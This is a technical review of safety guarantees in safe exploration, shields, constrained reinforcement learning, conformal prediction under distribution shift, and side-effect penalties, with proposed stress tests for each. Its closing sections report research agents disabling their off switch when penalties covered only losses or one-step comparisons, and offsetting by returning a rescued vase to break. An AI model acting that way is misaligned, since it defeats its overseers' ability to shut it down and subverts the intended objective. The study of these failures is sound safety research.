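Researchers disagree about whether a slope limit is easier to know than a norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that engineers can derive a slope limit from physics or detailed simulations, and should judge each case separately. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the norm, and that functions may be steepest just outside the safe region. Their example is a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to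 about 0.00005 if *a* is 0.9999 but grows to about 22,000 if *a* is 1.0001. Engineers measuring only on the safe side, where *a* is below 1, would see almost no sign of this steep rise.

An engineer can understand a slope limit and argue about it, which is hard to do with an RKHS norm. But Fiedler and colleagues accept that a slope limit set very high for caution would also stop exploration. They have no proof that LoSBO explores enough to find the best setting, and suspect that it fails to do so for some functions.

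### Estimating the norm from data

The obvious estimate of the norm is the norm of the Gaussian process's posterior mean. This estimate approaches the true value from below, as it did for the optimiser that had sampled four of nine bumps, so using it directly would be unsafe.

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) generate random functions that fit the data so far and set the norm bound B above the average of their norms. The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average over infinitely many such functions. They acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate this assumption, especially ones with a very large norm when there are few data points and the bumps in the random functions are too small.

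They also ran a test close to this case, on only one function. The true norm was 2, SafeOpt was given a B of 0.4, and PACSBO drew its random bumps from a range 25 times narrower than usual. SafeOpt made unsafe trials, while PACSBO stayed safe. In such a case, PACSBO relies mostly on a neural network that predicts the norm, and they concede that the formal bound then means little. So PACSBO's safety in this test came from a part of the method that the theorem doesn't cover.

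The 2025 method instead assumes that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. With the published settings, it generates 1,000 random functions, can ignore roughly the 77 with the largest norms, and sets B to at least the next largest norm. The combined guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. The statistical step succeeds with 99% confidence, and even then the guaranteed chance of staying safe is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

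The estimate was too low for two of the 200 test functions, well within the permitted 10%. But the researchers made the test functions in much the same way as the method makes its random ones, by adding up bumps at random places, so the assumption was close to true and the result mainly confirms the theorem.

Their robot simulations are a better test because the safety functions weren't built from random bumps. They trained controllers for six simulated tasks, changed the environments (for example, by adding wind to a lunar lander task), then let each method adjust the controllers. Their method made no unsafe trials and improved the score on every task. SafeOpt with a small norm often made unsafe trials, such as crashing the lander, and with a large norm it mostly explored too little or stopped early. They also tuned a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial, but even if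 the trials were independent, 30 safe trials are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% per trial.

These results are encouraging, but nobody measured how far the simulated tasks were from meeting the assumption. A tester could draw a degradation curve by generating functions with bumps 2, 5 and 10 times larger than those the method draws, and recording how often the estimate is too low. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about which functions occur in nature. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, learn such a belief from data on earlier tasks, so the risk becomes that the new task doesn't resemble the old ones.

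### Counting failures while running

Zhang and colleagues' own method, SAFE-BOCP, needs no limit on the function. It uses an idea from conformal prediction, keeping a running total that rises after each unsafe trial and falls slightly after each safe one. The band widens as the total rises. Once the total reaches 1, the band becomes infinitely wide, and only the settings known to be safe at the start remain available. The total can therefore never go far above 1, which caps the number of unsafe trials whatever the function looks like.

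A target of 10% allows at most two unsafe trials out of 20. SAFE-BOCP met this target with both the right and the wrong kernel. With the right kernel, it reached 84.5% of the best possible score, compared with about 83% for SafeOpt. With the wrong kernel, it reached about 87.5%, so the mismatch didn't hurt its performance in this example.

In exchange, the user must accept some unsafe trials. That is reasonable for film recommendation, one of the paper's applications, where "unsafe" means the viewer rates the film below four stars out of five, but it makes no sense if the first unsafe trial destroys the robot.

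SAFE-BOCP also has to detect its failures. When readings are noisy, it counts any reading below a safety margin as a failure, and the size of that margin depends on a known limit on how often large errors occur. If a faulty sensor missed half of all failures, SAFE-BOCP could keep the counted failure rate at 10% while the true rate was 20%. A tester should therefore corrupt the failure signal while keeping the function unchanged.

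### Shields built on the wrong model

Other safe exploration methods rely on a model of how the environment responds to actions. A *shield* is a program that blocks any action by a learning agent that, according to the model, could lead to an unsafe state. If the model is right, the agent can learn by trial and error without ever reaching an unsafe state.

For example, a shield might be used to keep a 100-litre tank from overflowing. In the shield's model, opening the valve for a minute adds at most 10 litres, so the shield allows it only when the tank contains 90 litres or less. If the valve really adds 10.5 litres, the tank overflows whenever it contained more than 89.5 litres when the valve opened.

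How often this happens depends on the agent. One that opens the valve at random levels between 0 and 90 litres causes an overflow about 0.6% of the time. An agent that earns reward for a full tank will learn to wait until the level is exactly 90, and then the tank overflows every time. The model is wrong by the same 5% in both cases. Testing the shield with an untrained agent would show a failure rate about 180 times lower than after training. It is therefore important to test a shield with an agent that has trained against it for a long time, preferably on a task that rewards going close to the limit.

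In this example, a simple monitor could catch the error before anything spills. The first time the valve opens with the tank half full, the level rises by 10.5 litres, although the model allows at most 10. Fulton and Platzer proposed a design of this kind in 2018 for controllers with a formal safety proof. While observations match the model, the agent may choose only among actions that the proof covers. When they no longer match, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states that the model describes. The proof doesn't guarantee safety during this recovery, because no verified model predicts what the actions will do.

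### When the average cost exceeds its limit

Some reinforcement learning methods promise less than a shield does. *Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits the expected total cost of a policy, where each unsafe event adds to the cost. It improves the policy in small steps and aims to keep the expected cost at or below a limit c after every step. Its theorem allows some excess:

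expected cost ≤ c + √(2κ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

Here κ limits how much the policy can change in one step, and the discount factor γ gives later costs less weight. The term ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one.

With typical values of κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and with ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each time step can cost at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the theorem excludes nothing. CPO's safety in practice therefore depends on how much better the algorithm does than its worst case.

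The program people run also differs from the algorithm in the theorem, because it estimates costs from a limited number of episodes and only approximates the exact optimisation. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. CPO exceeded its cost limits on nearly all the tasks, which they attributed to approximation errors. A simpler method, which raises the penalty on costs whenever they exceed the limit, stayed closer to the limits, although it had no comparable guarantee for each step.

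## Conformal prediction when new data differ from the calibration data

Conformal prediction works with any predictor, even a bad one, and unlike safe exploration, it needs neither a limit on an unknown function nor a model of the environment. Its main assumption is that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Data collected over time often break this assumption. Testers can also easily break it on purpose, then count how often the prediction sets contain the correct answer.

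### From nine past errors to a margin

*Split conformal prediction* starts with a trained model and some calibration examples that were not used to train it. Suppose a company's model predicts delivery times, and its errors on nine calibration deliveries, from smallest to largest, were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 20 minutes. The company wants intervals that contain the true time for 80% of deliveries.

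With n calibration examples and a target of 1 − α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Here k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the margin is 11 minutes. If the model predicts 40 minutes for a new delivery, the interval runs from 29 to 51 minutes.

The coverage guarantee comes from ranking the new delivery's unknown error together with the other nine. If the ten errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true time exactly when the new error is among the eight smallest, which happens with probability 8/10. This argument holds for any model, but a bad model makes larger errors and so gets wider intervals. For 95% coverage, k would be 10, and because there are only nine calibration errors, the interval would have to be infinite.

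When the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, a *score* replaces the error. A common score is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to an answer. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guaranteed coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new examples. A company whose nine past errors happened to be small would use intervals that are too narrow until it recalibrated. With nine examples and an 80% target, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 examples and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 0.9 points. A tester who measures 89% coverage with a single set of 1,000 hasn't shown that anything is wrong, and should repeat the test with fresh calibration sets.

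### How much coverage a shift can cost

Suppose calibration scores follow a standard normal distribution and the calibration set is large. The threshold for 90% coverage is then 1.28. If new scores are higher by δ standard deviations on average, coverage becomes Φ(1.28 − δ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal number is below x.

| Rise in average score (δ) | Total variation distance | Actual coverage | Minimum for a single shift | Minimum from the general bound |
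|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 88% | 86% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 78% | 70% | 54% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 61% | 52% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 24% | 22% | 0% |

Coverage declines gradually, but a shift of 0.5 more than doubles the share of sets that miss the correct answer, from 10% to 22%. The relative increase is larger for stricter targets. With a 99% target, a shift of 0.5 raises the miss rate from 1% to 3.4%, and a shift of 1 raises it to 9.2%. A shift toward lower scores raises coverage but leaves the sets larger than they need to be. If new scores are lower by 0.5, coverage rises from 90% to 96%.

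The "single shift" column assumes that the calibration examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the new example is an independent draw from another. Coverage then falls by at most the total variation distance between the two score distributions.

Real data can be messier, with every example coming from a slightly different distribution or depending on earlier ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that covers these cases too:

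lost coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Each calibration example i has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the user fixes in advance. Standard conformal prediction sets every weight to 1. The quantity dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the list of all n + 1 scores and the distribution of the same list with the new score and the ith calibration score swapped. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and the original guarantee holds. For independent examples, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. The last column of the table uses this formula. The resulting bound is looser than the one from the simpler argument for a single clean shift, but it applies much more widely.

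Giving older examples less weight helps when data drift. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each new example, the bound for 1,000 equally weighted calibration examples allows a coverage loss of about 10 percentage points. Giving each example 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one reduces that allowance to about 2 points, but makes the threshold as noisy as one based on about 200 equally weighted examples. Weights that shrink too fast make the method useless, because with a 90% coverage target, every interval is infinite if each weight is 0.9 times the next newer one or less.

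Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch of Australian electricity-use data, while their weighted version stayed close to the target. They also show that fixed weights do not reduce coverage when the data are exchangeable.

Users cannot calculate the bound in practice without knowing the distributions, so they need some idea of how the data are likely to change. The distances are measured on scores, so even a large change in the inputs does not harm coverage if the model does not use whatever changed, but a change in the scores can ruin coverage even when the inputs stay the same.

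### A language model at a different temperature

Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the questions the same and changed only the language models' temperature and numerical precision. Coverage fell most on MMLU-Pro, one of their four benchmarks. The table shows average coverage over the eight models at a temperature of 0.5 and four-bit precision.

| Benchmark | Matching calibration | Average mismatch | Worst mismatch |
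|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

Average coverage under mismatch also varied between models. On DBpedia-14, a task with 14 possible labels, it ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The mismatch increased Qwen2.5-7B's coverage, which was 90.8% with matching calibration.

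Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that predicts whether coverage will rise or fall, but the effect of temperature on probabilities suggests a direction. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and gives them probabilities of 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0.5, those probabilities become 98.8% and 1.2%. If calibration at a temperature of 2 produced a threshold that admits any answer with a probability of at least 20%, the prediction set contains both answers at that temperature but only the more likely one at 0.5.

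As the temperature in use falls towards zero, the set shrinks to the model's most probable answer, and coverage approaches the model's accuracy. That accuracy is far below 90% on a hard benchmark such as MMLU-Pro, but may be above 90% on an easy one. Qwen2.5-7B's results on DBpedia-14 fit this explanation. Its matched sets contained 0.92 answers on average, so some must have been empty, and the model was accurate enough to reach 90% coverage while sometimes giving no answer.

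Pooling calibration data from all 12 combinations of temperature and precision didn't fix coverage, which was 68.6% on MMLU-Pro. This is because a pooled threshold guarantees coverage only on average over the same mixture of combinations, and the models ran at just one of them.

Doula and Mühlhäuser test two more cautious remedies. The simpler one calculates a separate threshold for each combination and always uses the largest. The proof is that a larger threshold can only add answers to a set, so coverage is at least as high as with the correct threshold. This holds for any of the 12 combinations, but not for one outside the list, such as a temperature of 0.3.

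The other remedy first narrows down which combinations could be in use, based on the sizes of the sets that all 12 thresholds produce for a question. It then applies the largest threshold among the remaining combinations. To reach 90% coverage overall, it allows a 5% chance of ruling out the true combination and a 5% chance that the set for that combination misses the correct answer. The second step therefore needs thresholds for 95% coverage, which makes the sets larger. The guarantee is also weaker, because it holds on average over a mixture of combinations, and that mixture must resemble the mixture in the calibration data.

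Both remedies restored coverage almost everywhere but made the sets larger. On MMLU-Pro, sets contained 7.1 answers on average with matching calibration, 7.5 with the largest threshold and 8.6 with the narrowed list. For two models, the narrowed list gave sets of about 9.5 answers that always included the correct one, which suggests they contained every option. The increase can be much larger. On DBpedia-14, the average set for Gemma-2-2B grew from 3.5 labels to 6.0 with the largest threshold and 10.8 with the narrowed list.

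Using the largest threshold probably adds few answers to the prediction sets on MMLU-Pro because a low temperature already needs a threshold close to the largest. A model at a high temperature would spread its probability more evenly, and the same threshold could admit nearly every answer. Even the matched sets weren't very informative, since they included about three quarters of the options.

### Eight tasks in one pandemic

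Changing a temperature is a realistic but artificial violation. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) uses a natural one, the COVID-19 pandemic. In each of its eight tasks, a model fills in a field of a company's sales records, such as the payment terms. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Lee trained them on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July, and measured coverage on the other half and on later records. The target coverage was 90%, and each figure is an average over 50 training runs.

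| Task | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Points lost | Importance of the top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
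| Delivery terms, per sale | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

All eight tasks covered the same months, but three lost more than 70 points of coverage and one lost almost none. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task, but the strength of that shift correlated with the loss of coverage at no more than 0.19. The size of the input shift would therefore be a poor horizontal axis for a degradation curve here.

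Lee proposes measuring a model's vulnerability by the share of its total feature importance that comes from its most important input (last column), which requires no later data. This share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with lost coverage, but only 0.29 with the size of the shift, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight tasks. Lee therefore interprets it as a measure of how much a model depends on one input, rather than how much the data have shifted. For the shipping conditions and sales group tasks, the most important input was the sales document number, and only about 2% of its values appeared in both the training and test records. The sales office model also depended heavily on one input, the sales organisation, but that input's values overlapped by 61%.

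New document numbers can't fully explain the collapse, because they appear in normal times too. Lee repeated the experiment with training data from 2018, calibration data from the first half of 2019 and test data from the second half. No task lost more than 2 points. This suggests that the passing of a few months wasn't enough to cause the collapse, although the control is imperfect because the training periods differed.

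In the three worst tasks, the models became more confident as their coverage collapsed, so someone watching for signs of uncertainty would have thought the models were improving. The averages also obscure how badly some runs did. In the sales group task, average coverage after July was 12.4%, but the median was 0.5%. In the shipping point task, the average was 72.7% and the median was 89.9%, so most runs were fine and a few failed badly.

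The evidence for the vulnerability measure is weaker than its correlations suggest. Adding eight outside datasets gave a correlation of 0.85 over 16 tasks, but four of the eight had no real shift. Those four had a low concentration, so they would have supported the measure whether or not concentration causes failures. Among the other four, the measure flagged one collapse of 81.8 points and missed an average loss of 15.9 points. In the original eight tasks, its correlation with lost coverage was also much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43). The measure is probably best used as a warning sign for gradient-boosted trees.

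### Giving more weight to similar examples

Conformal prediction can give more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new data. Suppose that, at the current threshold, prediction sets contain the correct answer for 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. If 20% of the calibration questions are hard, overall coverage is 90%. Coverage falls to 82.5% if half of the new questions are hard, and to 70% if all are. If the new mixture is known, reweighting the calibration questions to match it can restore 90% coverage.

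Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that reweighting works exactly under covariate shift if the user knows how much more or less common each input has become. This ratio is very hard to estimate for prompts to a language model, since almost every prompt is unique. Barber and colleagues add that, unlike their own fixed weights, this method has no guarantee even on unchanged data. Reweighting with a poor estimate of the ratio can therefore create a problem even when the data have not changed.

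In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. They then train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones, and give more weight to the calibration prompts that resemble new ones. They also put a fixed extra weight on an infinite score, which makes the prediction sets more conservative when few calibration prompts resemble the new ones.

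They tested this on 16 language models by calibrating on one subject of a multiple-choice benchmark and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With standard conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several models fell short on more than half of their pairs. Reweighting raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where coverage had been worst, while the prediction sets grew only modestly. Some pairs remained below 90%, which the theorem permits because its coverage guarantee is reduced by a term for any remaining difference between the score distributions. That term is small only if prompts with similar embeddings have similar scores, and checking this on the new subject would require its correct answers.

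Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, study the situation in the example with easy and hard questions, where the proportions of known groups change but the distribution within each group does not. They train a classifier to estimate which group each new input belongs to, then weight the calibration data accordingly. One version requires the classifier to be right on average for each value it predicts. Another averages the classifier's predictions over a batch of new inputs, so only the estimated share of each group has to be correct.

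Both versions reached the 95% coverage target in all 100 tested mixtures of 26 image groups. Standard conformal prediction fell short in some mixtures. A worst-case method, which used the threshold for the hardest group, never fell short, but its coverage was far above 95%. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that uses similar embeddings instead of group labels. It has no proof, and it reached the target in most but not all mixtures.

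| Repair | What must now be true | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights (Barber and colleagues) | The examples with low weights are the ones that differ most | A rough idea of how the data change |
| Reweighting by inputs (Tibshirani and colleagues) | The relation between input and answer is unchanged, and the ratios are correct | The ratios, or enough new inputs to estimate them |
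| Reweighting by embeddings (Lin and colleagues) | Similar embeddings have similar scores | A batch of new prompts |
| Estimating the mixture (Wang and colleagues) | New data come only from known groups, and the classifier estimates their shares correctly | Group labels for the calibration data |
| Largest threshold (Doula and Mühlhäuser) | The system runs at one of the listed settings | Calibration data for every setting |

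Testers should therefore also test the new assumption behind each repair. In the image experiment, for instance, all 100 mixtures contained only the classifier's 26 groups. A tester could add a harder 27th group and raise its share from 0 to 50%. The classifier would have to assign these images to the original 26 groups, and coverage would probably fall as their share grew.

### Correcting the threshold after every answer

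Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop exchangeability altogether. Their method makes a prediction, learns the correct answer and then adjusts. It keeps a working error level αₜ, which starts at the target α, and updates it after each step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

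The proof is little more than bookkeeping. If the working level falls below 0, the next set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises again. If the level rises above 1, the next set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change over T steps is γ times the difference between the number of misses that the target allows and the actual number. Since the total change is limited, so is that difference:

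|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. But the guarantee is weak over short runs. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 steps, the share of misses could be as high as 28%. After 10,000 steps, it must be less than 2 percentage points above α.

The method can also miss many times in a row. Starting from a working level of 0.1, it could miss 23 times before its sets grew to include everything. If a calm period had raised the level to 0.3, it could miss 67 times. A step size of 0.05 would cut the 23 misses to 3, but the sets would change size wildly from one step to the next. Shrinking the steps over time avoids this trade-off if the data are stable. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), shrinking steps can preserve the long-run guarantee when scores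 are bounded, while letting the threshold settle at the right value when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show four on which a fixed error level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90% on all 12. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, in which 23 consecutive misses would lower coverage by only 4.6 points. A tester who cares about performance in a crisis should also report the longest run of misses.

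A stronger guarantee for short periods needs more assumptions. The original theory required a known amount of shift, data from a particular kind of random process and a model that is never retrained. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), describes all three assumptions as unreasonable in practice and removes them. To turn its result into a bound on coverage, it still assumes that coverage changes smoothly with the working level.

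A method can meet the long-run guarantee and still be useless. For example, a method that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage. Something close to this can happen in practice. Lee applied adaptive conformal inference to the pandemic data and raised coverage in the three worst tasks by 48 to 72 percentage points. But in the sales group task, the sets contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible groups, or at least 340 groups.

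The method also needs the correct answer after each prediction. This is easy to get for tomorrow's share price, but much harder for a medical summary that nobody checks or a question that a user asks a language model because they don't know the answer. As with SAFE-BOCP, which controls its failures in a similar way, the guarantee covers only the misses that someone records.

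## Penalties on side effects when the baseline or the feedback is wrong

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and there is a vase on the shortest path. If its reward depends only on the box, the robot will break the vase. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so some methods subtract a general penalty for changing the world. This is *impact regularisation*. At each step, the agent receives

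task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline state is what the world would be like under some default, usually the agent doing nothing. The deviation measure d quantifies how far the current state is from the baseline, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Side-effect penalties have much weaker guarantees than the other families of methods. No theorem shows that the original versions keep side effects below a stated level. They depend on the choice of baseline, deviation measure and weight (λ), and each choice assumes something about the world, so a tester has to build worlds in which those assumptions are false. A newer method adjusts λ while the agent runs and has a bound, which a tester can break by violating the assumptions behind its proof.

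### Measuring what an agent can no longer do

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by the states that the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with each step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

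d = average of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

A simpler measure, *unreachability*, is 1 − R(current; baseline). It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent can't get back to the baseline, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability penalizes breaking many vases more than breaking one, but sometimes only slightly more. Suppose 100 vases are the only things in a room that can change, and the penalty ignores how long a state takes to reach. Breaking one vase puts half of the combinations of broken and intact vases out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all 100 gives a penalty of almost 1, so the other 99 vases together add no more to the penalty than the first.

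*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The agent then receives

task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

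With one auxiliary goal for each vase, the penalty for breaking all 100 would be 100 times the penalty for breaking one. But the designers would have to know that vases matter. Turner and colleagues instead generate the goals at random, hoping that an action that ruins the designers' real goal will usually affect random goals too.

They prove only that the penalty and the learned values converge, which doesn't mean that the resulting behaviour is safe. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, add a bound for reversible changes. If the agent can certainly get from one state to another and back, taking at most k steps each way, then the best total it could earn on any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

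(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.97, an agent could earn a return of at most 33.3. The bound on its loss is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo, 8.8 for ten steps and 31.7 for 100. The bound therefore allows almost any loss for changes that are slow to reverse, and it doesn't cover irreversible ones.

### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues built small gridworlds to expose bad choices of baseline and deviation measure. They compared three baselines: the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, and the state that would exist if it had skipped only its latest action (*stepwise inaction*). The table shows the results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

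| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes away a person's food | Behaves well |
| Never having acted | Behaves well | Saves the vase, then breaks it (most versions) |
| Stepwise inaction | Behaves well | Behaves well |

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the agent can't return to the starting state, so an agent whose baseline is the starting state removes the dish from the belt. This is called *interference*. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, this agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The routes with and without interference are equally long, so even a small penalty can determine which one the agent takes. This environment breaks the assumption that only the agent changes the world.

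Unreachability passed this test with the starting-state baseline because the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1 and didn't affect its choices. Comparing the result with that of an agent without a penalty makes this kind of false pass easier to spot.

In the vase world, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalised at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. If 15 steps remain and the penalty is 2 per step, this can avoid almost 30 in penalties. The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive because it penalises each change only once. Some versions of the penalty that counted only irreversible losses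 also worked well with the never-acted baseline, since taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

A third environment tests the deviation measure. The agent must push a box out of its way, either sideways or into a corner where it stays stuck. Both moves are strictly irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability measure therefore assigns both moves the maximum penalty, and with every baseline, the agent using it took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility came close to the best score.

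Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights for each method and kept the one with the best score on a performance measure hidden from the agent. The failures are therefore stronger evidence than the successes. A method that fails at its best weight probably has a flaw that tuning can't fix, but a designer without the hidden score might not find the weight at which a successful method works.

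### Simulating the future to protect an off switch

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five gridworlds, changing one design choice at a time. Their full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person. It put a rescued vase back on the belt when the baseline was what would have happened if it had never acted.

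When the penalty applied only to decreases in attainable utility, the agent disabled its off switch. Staying switched on increases what an agent can achieve, so a penalty on decreases doesn't discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in versions of both measures that used the never-acted baseline and penalised only decreases. Penalising both increases and decreases avoided the problem, but this can also discourage useful changes.

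The version that passed all five tests planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch, because it compared acting with doing nothing for just one step. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250.

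So the full method also assumes an accurate model, and neither paper tested it with an inaccurate one. A tester could corrupt the simulated results of the agent doing nothing in 1%, 5% and 20% of cases, and record how often the agent disables the switch at each rate.

### The weight of the penalty and the number of goals

In the gridworlds where the agent's task is to reach a goal square, the effect of λ is easy to calculate. Reaching the square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the agent can get no further reward on any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty is then exactly 1, which makes the net reward for finishing 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. Once λ is above 1, the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes. The agent stops being useful suddenly, but designers can predict the value of λ at which this happens. When λ is small, side effects return. The box world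 needed only about five random auxiliary goals, although the default was 30.

Results were less clear-cut in much larger worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. Damage to green cells, which the reward ignores, counts as a side effect. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli compared attainable utility preservation, using a single auxiliary goal, with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. They also tried a simple penalty on any difference from the starting state.

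| Task | New cells appear at random? | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | No | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove cells, easy | No | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells, more green cells | No | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
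| Create cells, with spawners | Yes | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

(The last column compares the starting-state penalty with attainable utility preservation.)

The starting-state penalty reduced side effects well in a static world. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward. This matches the sushi world result in a much larger setting, but two conditions don't show how much random change makes the penalty fail. Varying the rate at which cells appear would show how performance degrades as random change increases.

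Attainable utility preservation was also sensitive to its settings. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. One auxiliary goal worked well but more than two worked poorly, the opposite of what the gridworld results suggested. Turner and colleagues don't know why. The formula assumes the exact value of each auxiliary goal, but the program uses a learned estimate, so errors in several estimates may have added up.

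Most of these agents were trained and scored on the same eight levels. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty, even when every episode used a new level.

### When doing nothing is a bad default

The gridworlds assume that doing nothing is safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that this is false for any task that needs continuous control, such as driving on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but somebody has to define the default separately for each task.

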